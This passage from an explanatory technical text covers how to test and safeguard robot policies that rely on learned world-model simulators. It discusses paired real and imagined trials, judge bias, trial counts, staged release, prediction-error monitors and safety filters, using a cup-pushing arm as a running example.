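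People can also watch the robot and step in. Wu and colleagues moved their walking robot whenever it reached the end of the training area. They also gave it a protective shell and filtered out rapid changes in the motor commands, which could have damaged the motors. Even so, they warn that many hours of learning wear a robot out and that it may need repairs.

Interventions change what the simulator learns, though. Suppose a supervisor stops the arm every time the cup is about to fall. The recordings then contain many cups near the edge but no falls, so a simulator fitted to them may predict that the edge is harmless. Ross and Bagnell similarly ended a training flight when the helicopter strayed too far from its hovering position, so their recordings didn't show what happened beyond that limit. The engineer should therefore record each intervention as an event with a low reward. The policy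 then learns to avoid situations where someone had to stop it, even though the simulator still can't predict what would have happened without the intervention.

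## Testing whether imagined success predicts real success

Suppose the engineer retrains her simulator and trains a new policy in it, and the policy delivers the imagined cup safely in 95 of 100 rollouts. She still doesn't know how often the real arm will succeed. A replay test measures how well the simulator predicts the results of recorded actions, but in these rollouts the policy reacts to the simulator's own predictions. To find out how far she can trust the 95%, she has to run the same policies in the simulator and on the real arm.

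### The paired test

The comparison takes six steps:

1. Choose several policies that differ in quality, including some poor ones.
2. Place the cup and record the starting state.
3. Let each policy push the real cup from that state, in random order, then repeat with other starting states.
4. Start imagined rollouts from the same recorded states, with each policy choosing its actions from the predicted states.
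5. Score the real and the imagined attempts by the same written rule.
6. Compare the success rates, the ranking of the policies and the kinds of failure.

The starting states have to match between the real and imagined trials because some are easier than others. If the cups started closer to their targets in the real trials, the simulator would appear to underestimate success even if its predictions were perfect.

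The table shows a possible result for four invented policies.

| Policy | Real success | Imagined success | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | +30 |
| B | 35% | 60% | +25 |
| C | 50% | 70% | +20 |
| D | 65% | 80% | +15 |

The simulator ranks the policies in the correct order, and the Pearson correlation $r$, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, is exactly 1. But every imagined success rate is too high. If the engineer requires 75% success, she will release policy D, which succeeds in only 65% of real attempts. She can use a high correlation to help choose between policies, but not to judge whether any of them is good enough.

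Many studies also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For $n$ policies with real success rates $R_i$, it is

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{j}\;|R_i - R_j|\cdot v_{ij}$$

where $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator ranks policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. In the table it is 0. If the simulator had swapped C and D, each would contribute 0.15 and the MMRV would be 0.075. Like the correlation, this measure ignores overestimates that leave the order intact.

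The engineer can correct for a steady bias once she has the real results. The four points lie on the line

$$\text{real} = 1.5 \times \text{imagined} - 55$$

so she would expect a new policy with 90% imagined success to succeed in 80% of real attempts. This works only if the simulator's errors on the new policy follow the same line.

### Good rankings, biased rates

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Google DeepMind built both the simulator and the policies, and people scored the eight-second imagined attempts. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and imagined success rates correlated strongly with real ones but were lower.

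The study's real trials, more than 1,600 in total, also covered unfamiliar scenes. The team edited the starting image to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to handle, then rebuilt these scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator predicted fairly well how much each change would hurt performance ($r = 0.86$, MMRV 0.06). New objects hurt performance most. All five policies tested on them did poorly, which made the policies harder to tell apart.

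In *Ctrl-World*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) also found that imagined success was too low. They tested three publicly released policies on seven kinds of task in a simulator they had built. They started real and imagined attempts from the same camera images, and people judged the imagined ones. The simulator closely reproduced how well the policies followed instructions, but underestimated how often they completed the task. One reason is that a real robot often tries again after a failed attempt, and the simulator sometimes didn't show this. An underestimate caused by missing recoveries doesn't provide a safety margin, because the simulator could still miss accidents.

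*WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and East China Normal University, tested four policies on five tasks, with over 1,000 real trials. The researchers built the simulator themselves, and Google's Gemini 2.0 judged the videos. On three of the tasks, the correlation between imagined and real success averaged 0.94, compared with 0.41 for a conventional physics simulator. The result depended heavily on how the simulator received the robot's actions. Their version reads internal signals from the policy's network. When they used a compressed code for the actions instead, the correlation was −0.86, so better policies tended to get lower scores. Reading internal signals is also risky because they could identify the policy, and a simulator could then learn which policies usually succeed without predicting the effects of their actions.

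WorldGym, a simulator from Stanford, New York University and Google DeepMind, starts a rollout from one real camera frame, and an automatic judge scores the result. *WorldGym*, by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, reports that imagined and real success are highly correlated and that the simulator preserves policy rankings across versions, sizes and training checkpoints. A secondary summary, Papernotes' *WorldGym*, gives the correlation as 0.78. In 2026, *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* reran a WorldGym test with three policies, 17 tasks and five simulators. It took the real success rates from an earlier publication, which saves robot time but gives less control over whether the real and imagined attempts match.

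Some newer studies report even higher correlations. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), six policies each went through the same 90 sessions, for a total of 540 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the generated videos, and the correlation was 0.983. However, the simulator received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the policy didn't react to the imagined frames. If such actions come from a real attempt, they can reveal its outcome, because an arm that reaches down twice probably missed the first time. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* tested eight policies in 4,188 imagined rollouts and found a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a public leaderboard based on real tests.

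Such figures are based on very few policies. A simulator that ranked three policies at random would get the order right one time in six, and with four policies, one time in 24. The correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of five percentage points. If the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation will be about 0.98. If that standard deviation is only three points, the correlation will be about 0.51. The simulator's ranking is therefore less reliable when an engineer is choosing between similar policies, such as two late versions of the same one.

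Chance in the real trials also limits the correlation between imagined and real success. *Physical Canvas* (2026) tested three policies on four tasks, using three batches of 20 scenes for each combination, and several experts jointly judged the real attempts. Training the simulator to also predict physical states raised the average correlation from 0.60 to 0.89. But if a policy succeeds half of the time, its measured success rate will typically vary by about 11 percentage points across batches of 20, so even a perfect simulator would not reach a correlation of 1.

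A correlation measured in one laboratory may not hold in another. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 for its own simulator over 12 combinations of policy and task, but only 0.33 for Ctrl-World in the same test. This isn't a neutral ranking, because the developers of a new simulator have more reason to tune it for their own robot than to tune its competitors, but it shows that the engineer needs a paired test on her own robot.

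### Which way the error goes

The bias often depends on how good the policy is. ProWorld's results follow the line $y = 0.82x + 10.53$, where $x$ is the real and $y$ the imagined success rate in percent. A policy that succeeds in 10% of real attempts would score about 19% in imagination, and one that succeeds in 90% would score about 84%. Without failed attempts in the training data, the line was $y = 0.76x + 18.41$, and the weaker policy would have scored about 26%. The correlation was 0.93 without the failures and 0.95 with them, too small a difference to reveal the improvement.

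Other studies also found that weak policies looked better in simulation than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) used a physics simulator in place of the real environment and compared 24 combinations of task, difficulty and policy. The baseline video simulators showed robots completing tasks after failed grasps. DreamTrue's own simulator reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. Its average bias was only 0.4 points, because overestimates and underestimates mostly cancelled out. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), tasks were easier in both simulators than in reality, although the comparison used only five real attempts per task and policy.

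Real and imagined success rates can also match when the failures differ. Suppose a policy fails in six of 20 real attempts, leaving the cup short of its target once and knocking it off the table five times. If it leaves the cup short five times and knocks it off once in 20 imagined attempts, the success rates are the same, but the simulator has predicted only a fifth as many falls as actually happened.

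*PlayWorld* (2026) compared real and imagined attempts by both success rate and kind of failure. The success rates had a correlation of 0.88, with 20 real and 50 imagined attempts per policy. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested six simulators on two real humanoid robot tasks, sweeping up rubbish and collecting clothes, with four policy versions per task. It measured each simulator's errors in the type of failure and the stage at which it occurred. The most accurate simulator depended on the task and the measure. One simulator's error in the stage of failure was twice as large for sweeping as for collecting clothes, but its error in the type of failure was slightly smaller for sweeping.

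### Who decides that an imagined attempt succeeded?

An automatic judge saves people from watching thousands of videos, but its mistakes affect the success rate. If it recognises a share $a$ of the successes and wrongly passes a share $b$ of the failures, a policy with true success rate $p$ gets the score

$$a\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.2$, a policy that succeeds 10% of the time scores 27%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 83%. The ranking stays the same, but weak policies score too high and strong ones too low. ProWorld's line has the same shape, so an engineer can't tell from this pattern whether the simulator or the judge is causing the error.

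*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), an early version of WorldGym, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether a robot succeeded in generated videos. When tested on recorded videos of a real robot, GPT-4o recognised 81% of the successes and seldom marked a failure as a success. But this check did not cover generated videos, in which objects sometimes vanished or changed into something else.

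The judge may also receive too few frames to assess a rollout correctly. In the WorldGym test that *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* reran, the judge received only the first, middle and last frames of each rollout. If the arm bumped a person's hand between two of these frames and then completed the task, the judge would count the rollout as a success.

*World-Gymnast* (2026) runs its judge five times and takes the majority answer. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if a misleading frame causes the same error in every run, taking the majority doesn't help.

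The dependence is closer when a single network generates both the video and the verdict, as in *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model*. A network that wrongly keeps an overhanging cup upright will probably also report success. A separate judge doesn't solve this, because a clean video of a cup standing near the edge would convince a person too. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* gives its judge a scoring guide meant to keep simulator errors out of the results. Such a guide can help the judge reject a video in which the cup vanishes, but not one in which the cup looks plausible and is in the wrong place.

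To separate the automatic judge's errors from the simulator's, the engineer can have the judge score recordings of the real attempts and have people score a sample of the imagined ones. If the judge's scores for real recordings are wrong, the judge itself is biased. If its scores differ from people's only on generated videos, visual flaws in those videos are probably the cause. Any remaining difference between people's scores for real and imagined attempts comes mainly from the simulator.

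### A policy trained in the simulator that tests it

Most of these studies compared policies that had learned from real data rather than inside the simulator, where they could have adapted to its errors. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator.

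Suppose the engineer adds policy E, which she trained in the simulator and which leaves cups hanging over the edge, to the four invented ones. E succeeds in 95% of imagined attempts, so her correction line predicts 87.5% real success, but it succeeds in only 10% of real attempts. She could not have foreseen this from the results for the first four policies, which had a correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0. Adding E changes the correlation to −0.02 and the MMRV to 0.37.

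Quevedo, Liang and Yang produced a milder version of this problem. They used LIBERO's simulated tasks as the real environment and tested a policy called OpenVLA. Some of the learned simulator's training data came from OpenVLA's own attempts. They then added random noise to OpenVLA's actions.

| Policy | Success in LIBERO | Success in the learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average of four task groups | 67% | 42% |
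| With a little noise | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise | 6% | 28% |
| With the most noise | 0% | 12% |

The learned simulator ranked the three noisy policies correctly, but it scored the least noisy one above the original policy, which did 58 points better in LIBERO. The standard error on the 50% score was 15 points, so the reversal could be chance, but the real difference still did not show up in the simulator's scores. A policy trained to raise its imagined score could be overrated even more, because training can favor actions that exploit the simulator's errors, whereas random noise is added without regard to them.

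The paired test should include policies trained in the simulator, preferably from several stages of training, because policies can exploit the simulator's errors more as training continues. *WorldArena 2.0* trains policies in a learned simulator, scores them in a separate physics simulator, and separately tests their transfer to a physical robot. World-Gymnast trains its policy in WorldGym and then tests it on real robot arms. A second learned simulator is a weaker check if it was trained on the same recordings, because it may also lack examples of falls.

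Real trials can also mislead if the engineer uses them to choose the policy, as happened in Kieto's ten-hero game. Suppose the engineer tests ten policies 20 times each, and each policy has a true success rate of 80%. The best will score 18.5 out of 20 on average, and there is a 90% chance that at least one will score 18 or more.

The final test therefore needs trials not used for training, tuning or selection. The engineer should finalize the policy, starting scenes, scoring rule and number of trials beforehand. If she changes the policy after seeing the results, those trials become part of its development and she needs a new set.

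### How many real trials?

Suppose the chosen policy succeeds in 18 of 20 new trials. To find the range of true success rates that fit this result, the engineer can keep every rate $p$ for which the observed 90% lies within 1.96 standard deviations:

$$|0.9 - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{20}}$$

Eighteen successes in 20 trials give a 95% interval of about 70% to 97% for the policy's true success rate. If the true rate were 70%, the standard deviation of the observed rate would be about ten points, so a result of 90% would be just within two standard deviations. The policy could plausibly fail anywhere from 3% to 30% of the time.

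Comparing two policies takes many more trials. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 80% and 90% requires about 200 trials of each policy.

For dangerous failures, the engineer hopes to see none at all. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing this result is

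$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be about 1%. At 1,000 pushes a day, that would be ten falls a day. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, she needs about 3,000 failure-free trials, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. If she tests ten kinds of cup 30 times each, and whether a cup falls depends only on its kind, she effectively has ten trials. Even if none fall, up to 26% of all kinds of cup could be unsafe.

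*GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports over 324,000 imagined evaluation rollouts across seven simulators and eight tasks. That many rollouts make the imagined success rate very precise but don't change its bias.

The simulator can still reduce the number of real trials if it predicts individual outcomes well. To estimate the real success rate, the engineer takes the average success of many imagined attempts and adds the average difference, real minus imagined, in the paired trials. Suppose both success rates are 80% and the outcomes differ in 10% of the pairs. The variance per pair is then 0.10, compared with 0.16 for a real trial alone, so 300 pairs give about the same precision as 480 real trials. If the outcomes differ in 30% of the pairs, the variance is 0.30, and she would do better to ignore the simulator. She also has to measure how often the outcomes agree using the policy she wants to release.

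### Releasing the policy in stages

Nobody knows how often a policy will drop real cups until it has pushed some, so a failure in the first trials should do little damage. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* recommends combining large-scale tests in simulation with careful, small-scale tests on hardware. The engineer can use imagined rollouts to find risky scenes, try those scenes with harmless props, and then gradually relax the limits on the arm. The numbers in this plan are invented, and suitable limits depend on the machine and a separate assessment of its hazards.

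| Stage | Top speed | Top force | Workspace | Setting | Trials without an unsafe event | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 m/s | 5 N | Middle of the table | Empty plastic cup, nobody within reach | 60 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.10 m/s | 10 N | Up to 5 cm from the edge | Plastic cup of water, cushion on the floor | 300 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.25 m/s | 15 N | Whole table | Ordinary cups, a supervisor with a stop button | 3,000 | 0.1% |

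Speed matters because a moving arm's energy grows with the square of its speed. At 0.25 metres per second, the arm carries 25 times as much energy as at 0.05. A separate controller should enforce the limits on speed, force and workspace, because a policy trained on false predictions can't be relied on to keep within those limits.

Success at one stage doesn't prove that the next is safe. A cup that slides under a slow push may tip over under a fast one, and trials in the middle of the table don't test what happens near the edge. Slowing the arm can also put the policy in states that didn't occur in training, so poor results in stage 1 may not mean poor results at full speed. The engineer should repeat the paired test whenever she relaxes a limit, and count only the trials from the current stage.

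She also has to decide in advance what happens after an unsafe event. She should return to the previous stage, find the cause and keep the failed run in her records. If she just started another run of 60 trials after each unsafe event, a policy with a 5% failure rate would have a 38% chance of passing at least one of ten runs, even though its chance of passing a single run is less than 5%. If she changes the policy, the count starts again from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different policy. Even after 3,000 trials without an unsafe event, the arm still needs checks while it operates, because rare failures remain possible and conditions can change, for example when the table is newly waxed.

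## Monitoring predictions while a physical machine acts

Suppose the arm has passed its release trials, and then someone waxes the table overnight. On the next push, the cup slides 20 millimetres instead of the predicted 10. The controller can measure this a tenth of a second later. It can't undo that push, but it can plan the next one from the cup's true position, raise an alarm or stop the arm.

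### Planning again after every action

Model-predictive control starts a new plan from every new measurement. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, describe a version called PETS:

1. Fit five probabilistic networks, each to its own random resample of the recorded transitions.
2. Measure the current state and make many copies of it, called particles.
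3. Draw candidate sequences of actions and roll the particles forward under each sequence. Every predicted state is a random draw from the distribution that one of the networks gives.
4. Average the rewards over the particles, draw new candidates close to the best sequences, and repeat the search a few times.
5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, then return to step 2.

Averaging over the particles lowers the score of a plan that ends well in only some of the rollouts. PETS matched the final performance of model-free methods on several simulated tasks with far less data. On HalfCheetah, it needed an eighth of the samples soft actor-critic used. The comparison is of the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the replanning contributed.

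Replanning keeps the rollout error from building up over the task, because each measurement restarts the growth recursion. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1.1$, the error in the predicted state is at most 0.01 when the arm replans after every action and 0.16 when it replans after every ten, however long the task lasts. For a single rollout of 100 steps, the limit was 1,378. But the one-step error remains, and errors still build up inside each new plan. If the simulator wrongly predicts that an overhanging cup will still be upright in 30 steps, the planner can rank the wrong push as best now and repeat the mistake every time it replans.

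*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports planning of this kind on physical Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data. The simulator learned from less than 62 hours of robot video and the gripper's recorded positions, and it predicts compressed codes of future camera images. The planner receives a photograph of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted code is closest to the photograph's. On three reaching tasks, the gripper moved closer to its goal with every action and ended less than 4 centimetres away.

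The set-up made errors easy to correct. The planner considered only moves of up to about 13 centimetres, because the simulator had been trained on few larger ones. The system also waited for each move to finish before planning the next, which does no harm when a gripper has stopped slightly off course in mid-air.

A sliding cup doesn't wait. Suppose the planner chooses a quick shove that releases the cup at 0.6 metres per second, with its centre 5 centimetres from the edge. The simulator has learned a friction coefficient of 0.4, but the real coefficient is now 0.3. A cup released at speed $v$ slides a distance of

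$$\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². The simulator therefore predicts a slide of 4.6 centimetres, but the real cup would need 6.1 centimetres to stop. At the next measurement, a tenth of a second later, the cup is 5 millimetres ahead of the prediction. Its centre passes the edge 17 milliseconds after that. The new plan starts from the correct state, but the arm can't get to the other side of the cup in time.

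Wang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot's internal state loses the location of a hidden obstacle. The simulator predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and a delay in carrying out the commands leaves too little time to stop.

### Comparing each prediction with what happened

A prediction-error monitor calculates, after every action,

$$d_t = \left\| s_{t+1} - f_\theta(s_t, a_t) \right\|$$

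where $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are measured states. This is the one-step error on the states that the current policy actually reaches, which no earlier recording could supply. The monitor can also detect errors that all the models in an ensemble share. On the waxed table, five models might disagree by only 0.3 millimetres, while the monitor finds an error of 10 millimetres. If that happens in the middle of the table, the arm can stop long before the cup reaches the edge.

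The monitor can't warn of a failure if the predictions stay correct until it happens. For example, the simulator that extends the tabletop past its edge may predict every push correctly until the cup tips over. A faulty camera can also hide an error or produce a false one, because the monitor checks the predictions against the camera's measurements.

The engineer has to decide how large an error should set off the alarm. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting this threshold, requires only errors from normal operation that she didn't use to fit the simulator. Suppose she has 99 such errors from separate, comparable cases. She sorts them by size and takes the 95th smallest, say 2.1 millimetres, as her threshold.

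If a new error comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking of all 100 errors. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. For $N$ errors and a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the error with rank

$$\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \rceil$$

counted from the smallest. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 errors, and the threshold is then the largest of them. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 errors she might have collected. With one particular set, the actual rate will typically be two percentage points higher or lower.

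The calculation works for any distribution of errors and any simulator, though a poor simulator gets a high threshold. The 5% therefore limits how often the monitor stops the arm needlessly, but not how many dangerous pushes the monitor misses. For example, an error of 2 millimetres stays below the threshold even when the cup is 1 millimetre from tipping.

### When the 5% no longer holds

The ranking argument requires the old and new errors to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. A new policy can break this condition. If the errors follow a normal distribution around zero and a faster policy makes them 50% larger, the old threshold sets off an alarm on 19% of ordinary pushes instead of 5%. A slower policy makes errors smaller, so an error that is highly unusual for that policy may stay below the threshold. The engineer therefore has to collect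 new calibration data whenever she changes the policy.

False alarms also accumulate over long runs. Even if the errors at each step were independent, a 5% chance of a false alarm per step would produce at least one false alarm in 99.4% of 100-step runs. In practice, errors within a run depend on one another because every step involves the same cup on the same table. Ninety-nine errors from a single run may all be small because that cup slid predictably, so the engineer can learn little from them about the next cup.

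She can avoid both problems by ranking whole runs. She records 99 separate runs, notes the largest error in each, and uses the 95th smallest of these maxima as the alarm threshold. At most 5% of comparable new runs will then set off an alarm.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, calibrate by run in this way, but use ensemble disagreement instead of measured error. They found that using the maximum made the threshold so high that it missed many unfamiliar transitions, so they ignore the highest values in each run. For a robot that plays Jenga, they dropped the top 10% of values from each of 30 calibration runs and used the 28th smallest of the 30 resulting scores as the threshold. A comparable new run then has at least a 90% chance of keeping at least 90% of its steps below the threshold. That still allows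 ten alarms in a normal run of 100 steps, so a robot that stopped at the first alarm would often stop unnecessarily.

### Keeping a plan, replacing it or stopping

PETS discards most of each plan after one action, which wastes computation if the plan was good. Remonda, Veas and Luzhnica (2021), in *Acting upon Imagination*, tested four rules for continuing with an old plan:

- The latest prediction error is no larger than a chosen percentile of the errors that normally occur on the first step of a new plan.
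- The measured state lies within the range that the simulator predicted.
- The rest of the plan, simulated again from the measured state, leads to nearly the same states as before.
- The rest of the plan, simulated again, earns nearly the same rewards as before.

If the chosen rule fails, the program makes a new plan. The rules saved 20% to 80% of the computation, depending on the task, with an acceptable loss of reward. On Cart Pole, the program using the reward rule replanned at only 9% of the steps without a drastic loss of reward. Less computation could be saved on HalfCheetah, where performance fell sharply when the program replanned at fewer than 60% of the steps.

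All of these tests ran in MuJoCo, where a bad plan only lowers the reward. The rules that simulate the rest of the plan would also be useful on a physical machine, because they account for the consequences of an error. If a cup is four millimetres from its predicted position in the middle of the table, the plan's outcome hardly changes, but the same error near the edge may turn a predicted success into a predicted fall. However, both this prediction and the new plan come from the simulator that just made the error, so a physical arm also needs a limit beyond which it stops instead of planning again.

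Newer monitors watch the policy itself. Seo and colleagues cite Agia and colleagues (2024), who monitor a policy's consistency and progress, and Xu and colleagues (2025), who try to detect failures without any examples of failure. Seo and colleagues object that monitors for unfamiliar situations often detect a problem without providing an action that would prevent it.

### Overriding an action before it is too late

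A safety filter checks each action before the machine carries it out, and replaces the action if it would make a failure unavoidable. The filter therefore needs to recognise states that still look harmless but from which no action can prevent the failure. Control engineers find them with a method called reachability analysis. Let $\ell(s)$ be a safety margin that is negative once a failure has occurred. The safety value of a state is

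$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

This is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if the machine does everything it can to stay safe. Unlike a return, which adds up rewards, this minimum doesn't let a later success make up for an earlier failure.

For the cup, let $\ell$ be the distance from its centre to the edge. Just after the shove at 0.6 metres per second, this margin is still 5 centimetres. But the cup will slide 6.1 centimetres and the arm can't catch it, so $V$ is −1.1 centimetres. At 0.5 metres per second, the cup would slide only 4.2 centimetres, so $V$ would be 0.8 centimetres. A filter with the right friction coefficient would therefore block the faster shove and allow the slower one.

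Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, calculate $V$ inside a learned simulator that predicts compressed codes of images. This makes it possible to filter for failures that are hard to describe in equations, such as spilling. People label images that show a failure, and a classifier trained on these labels supplies $\ell$. Reinforcement learning in imagined rollouts then produces both $V$ and a safety policy that tries to keep $V$ high. For each action that the original policy proposes, the filter predicts the next state $\hat s'$ and applies the rule

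$$a = \begin{cases} \text{the proposed action} & \text{if } V(\hat s') > \epsilon \\ \text{the safety policy's action} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small safety margin.

In a simulated test, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one example, $V$ was negative by step 14, when the neighbouring blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect the failure until step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 attempts, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20%.

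In the hardware test, a Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The simulator had learned from 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed spills. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside. With the seal removed, this policy spilled sweets in 73.4% of its 15 runs (11 runs) without the filter and 26.4% (four runs) with it. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

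With only 15 runs, the four spills are compatible with a true spill rate anywhere from 11% to 52%. The filter still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms. These bags are stiffer, and Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the simulator recognised them as similar bags but couldn't predict how they would move.

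### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

The filter can prevent only the failures that its simulator predicts. Seo and colleagues give an example in which a simulated car drives towards a forbidden area missing from the recordings. As soon as the imagined car enters the area, the simulator moves it to a safe place elsewhere, so the filter would treat driving into the area as harmless.

Their version therefore counts a prediction as a failure if the ensemble's disagreement $u$ exceeds the calibrated threshold $u_{\max}$. The new safety margin is

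$$\tilde\ell = \min\big\{\ell,\; \kappa\,(u_{\max} - u)\big\}$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The filter then avoids unfamiliar transitions and also states from which the robot could no longer avoid them. To save computation, Seo and colleagues didn't train several complete simulators. They trained five small networks to predict the next code, and measured how much those disagree.

They tested the filter on a simulated robot that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 random starting positions.

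| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Trained only on successful attempts | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| Earlier filter, without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Uncertainty-aware filter | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The new filter prevented more failures but left more attempts unfinished. For a policy trained with a penalty for disagreement, it cut failures from 63% of attempts to 26%, though another 33% of attempts with the filter ran out of time. In this task at least, penalising uncertainty during training did not replace a check during operation.

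In the hardware test, a Franka arm had to remove a block from a Jenga tower. Seo and colleagues replayed the commands from 50 attempts that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with the new filter and in 82% with the earlier one. This is a large difference for 50 replays, but the replayed commands don't respond to the filter's corrections, so the test doesn't show whether the robot could still complete its move. The test also used roughly the same arrangement of blocks every time.

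When even the safety policy's action leads to an unfamiliar prediction, the filter's third option is to halt the robot and ask for human help. In the Jenga task, the robot continued when the target block was a slightly different colour and halted when the scene looked very different from the training data.

### The same simulator on both sides

A filter that relies on the policy's own simulator has the same weakness as a test in that simulator, and does not flag an overhanging cup. It also allows the shove at 0.6 metres per second, because the simulator's friction coefficient of 0.4 gives a safety value of +0.4 centimetres instead of −1.1. Requiring a margin of one centimetre would block this shove, but no reasonable margin helps when the simulator does not include the edge.

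Adding disagreement to the filter helps only where the models disagree. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the situation counts as familiar, and that their calibration does not guarantee the filter as a whole. Nakamura and colleagues also claim no formal guarantee, because the simulator, the classifier and the safety value can all be wrong.

A second safeguard helps much more if it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose a filter misses 10% of dangerous pushes, and so does a sensor at the edge of the tabletop. Together they miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same pushes. The table compares the safeguards in four invented situations.

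| Situation | Replanning | Prediction-error monitor | Uncertainty-aware filter | Edge sensor and speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow pushes, each half a millimetre out | Corrects the drift | No alarm | No override | Not needed |
| Newly waxed table | Corrects the next push | Alarm after the first push | No override, because the models agree | Stop the arm near the edge |
| Fast shove, few recordings | Too late | Too late | Blocks the shove | Prevent the speed |
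| Overhanging cup, no recorded falls | Repeats the error | Alarm when the cup falls | No override, because the models agree | Stop the arm before the overhang |

### Limits that need no simulator

The edge sensor might be a light beam across the table, or a second camera that only measures how far the cup is from the edge. It should not share a camera with the policy, because a dirty lens could cause errors in both. A force sensor in the wrist can also detect contact with a hand hidden from the cameras.

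The engineer can calculate the speed limit from basic physics. Suppose the arm keeps pushing for a tenth of a second after the sensor's signal, and the friction coefficient is at least 0.1, lower than any she has measured. A cup pushed at speed $v$ then needs a stopping distance of

$$0.1\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 0.1 \times 9.81}$$

in metres. At 0.25 metres per second, the top speed in the last stage of the release plan, this is 5.7 centimetres. At 0.05 metres per second it is only 0.6 centimetres, so the arm can still place cups near the edge if it slows down first. The separate controller from the release trials can enforce this limit as well. The limit rests on assumptions too, but she can test the friction and the delay directly, without running the policy.

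The controller also needs a stopping action that is itself safe. An arm pushing a cup slowly can simply stand still. An arm holding a full cup must keep its grip, so cutting the power could cause the spill that the stop was meant to prevent. A walking robot that locks its joints mid-step may fall over. The engineer therefore has to test the stop separately at every speed and load she allows, and make sure it triggers while it can still work. For example, at 0.6 metres per second and 5 centimetres from the edge, it is too late to save the cup by stopping the arm.

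After a stop, the arm should stay still until someone has found the cause. If it restarts before then, the policy will receive much the same measurements and probably choose the same push again.
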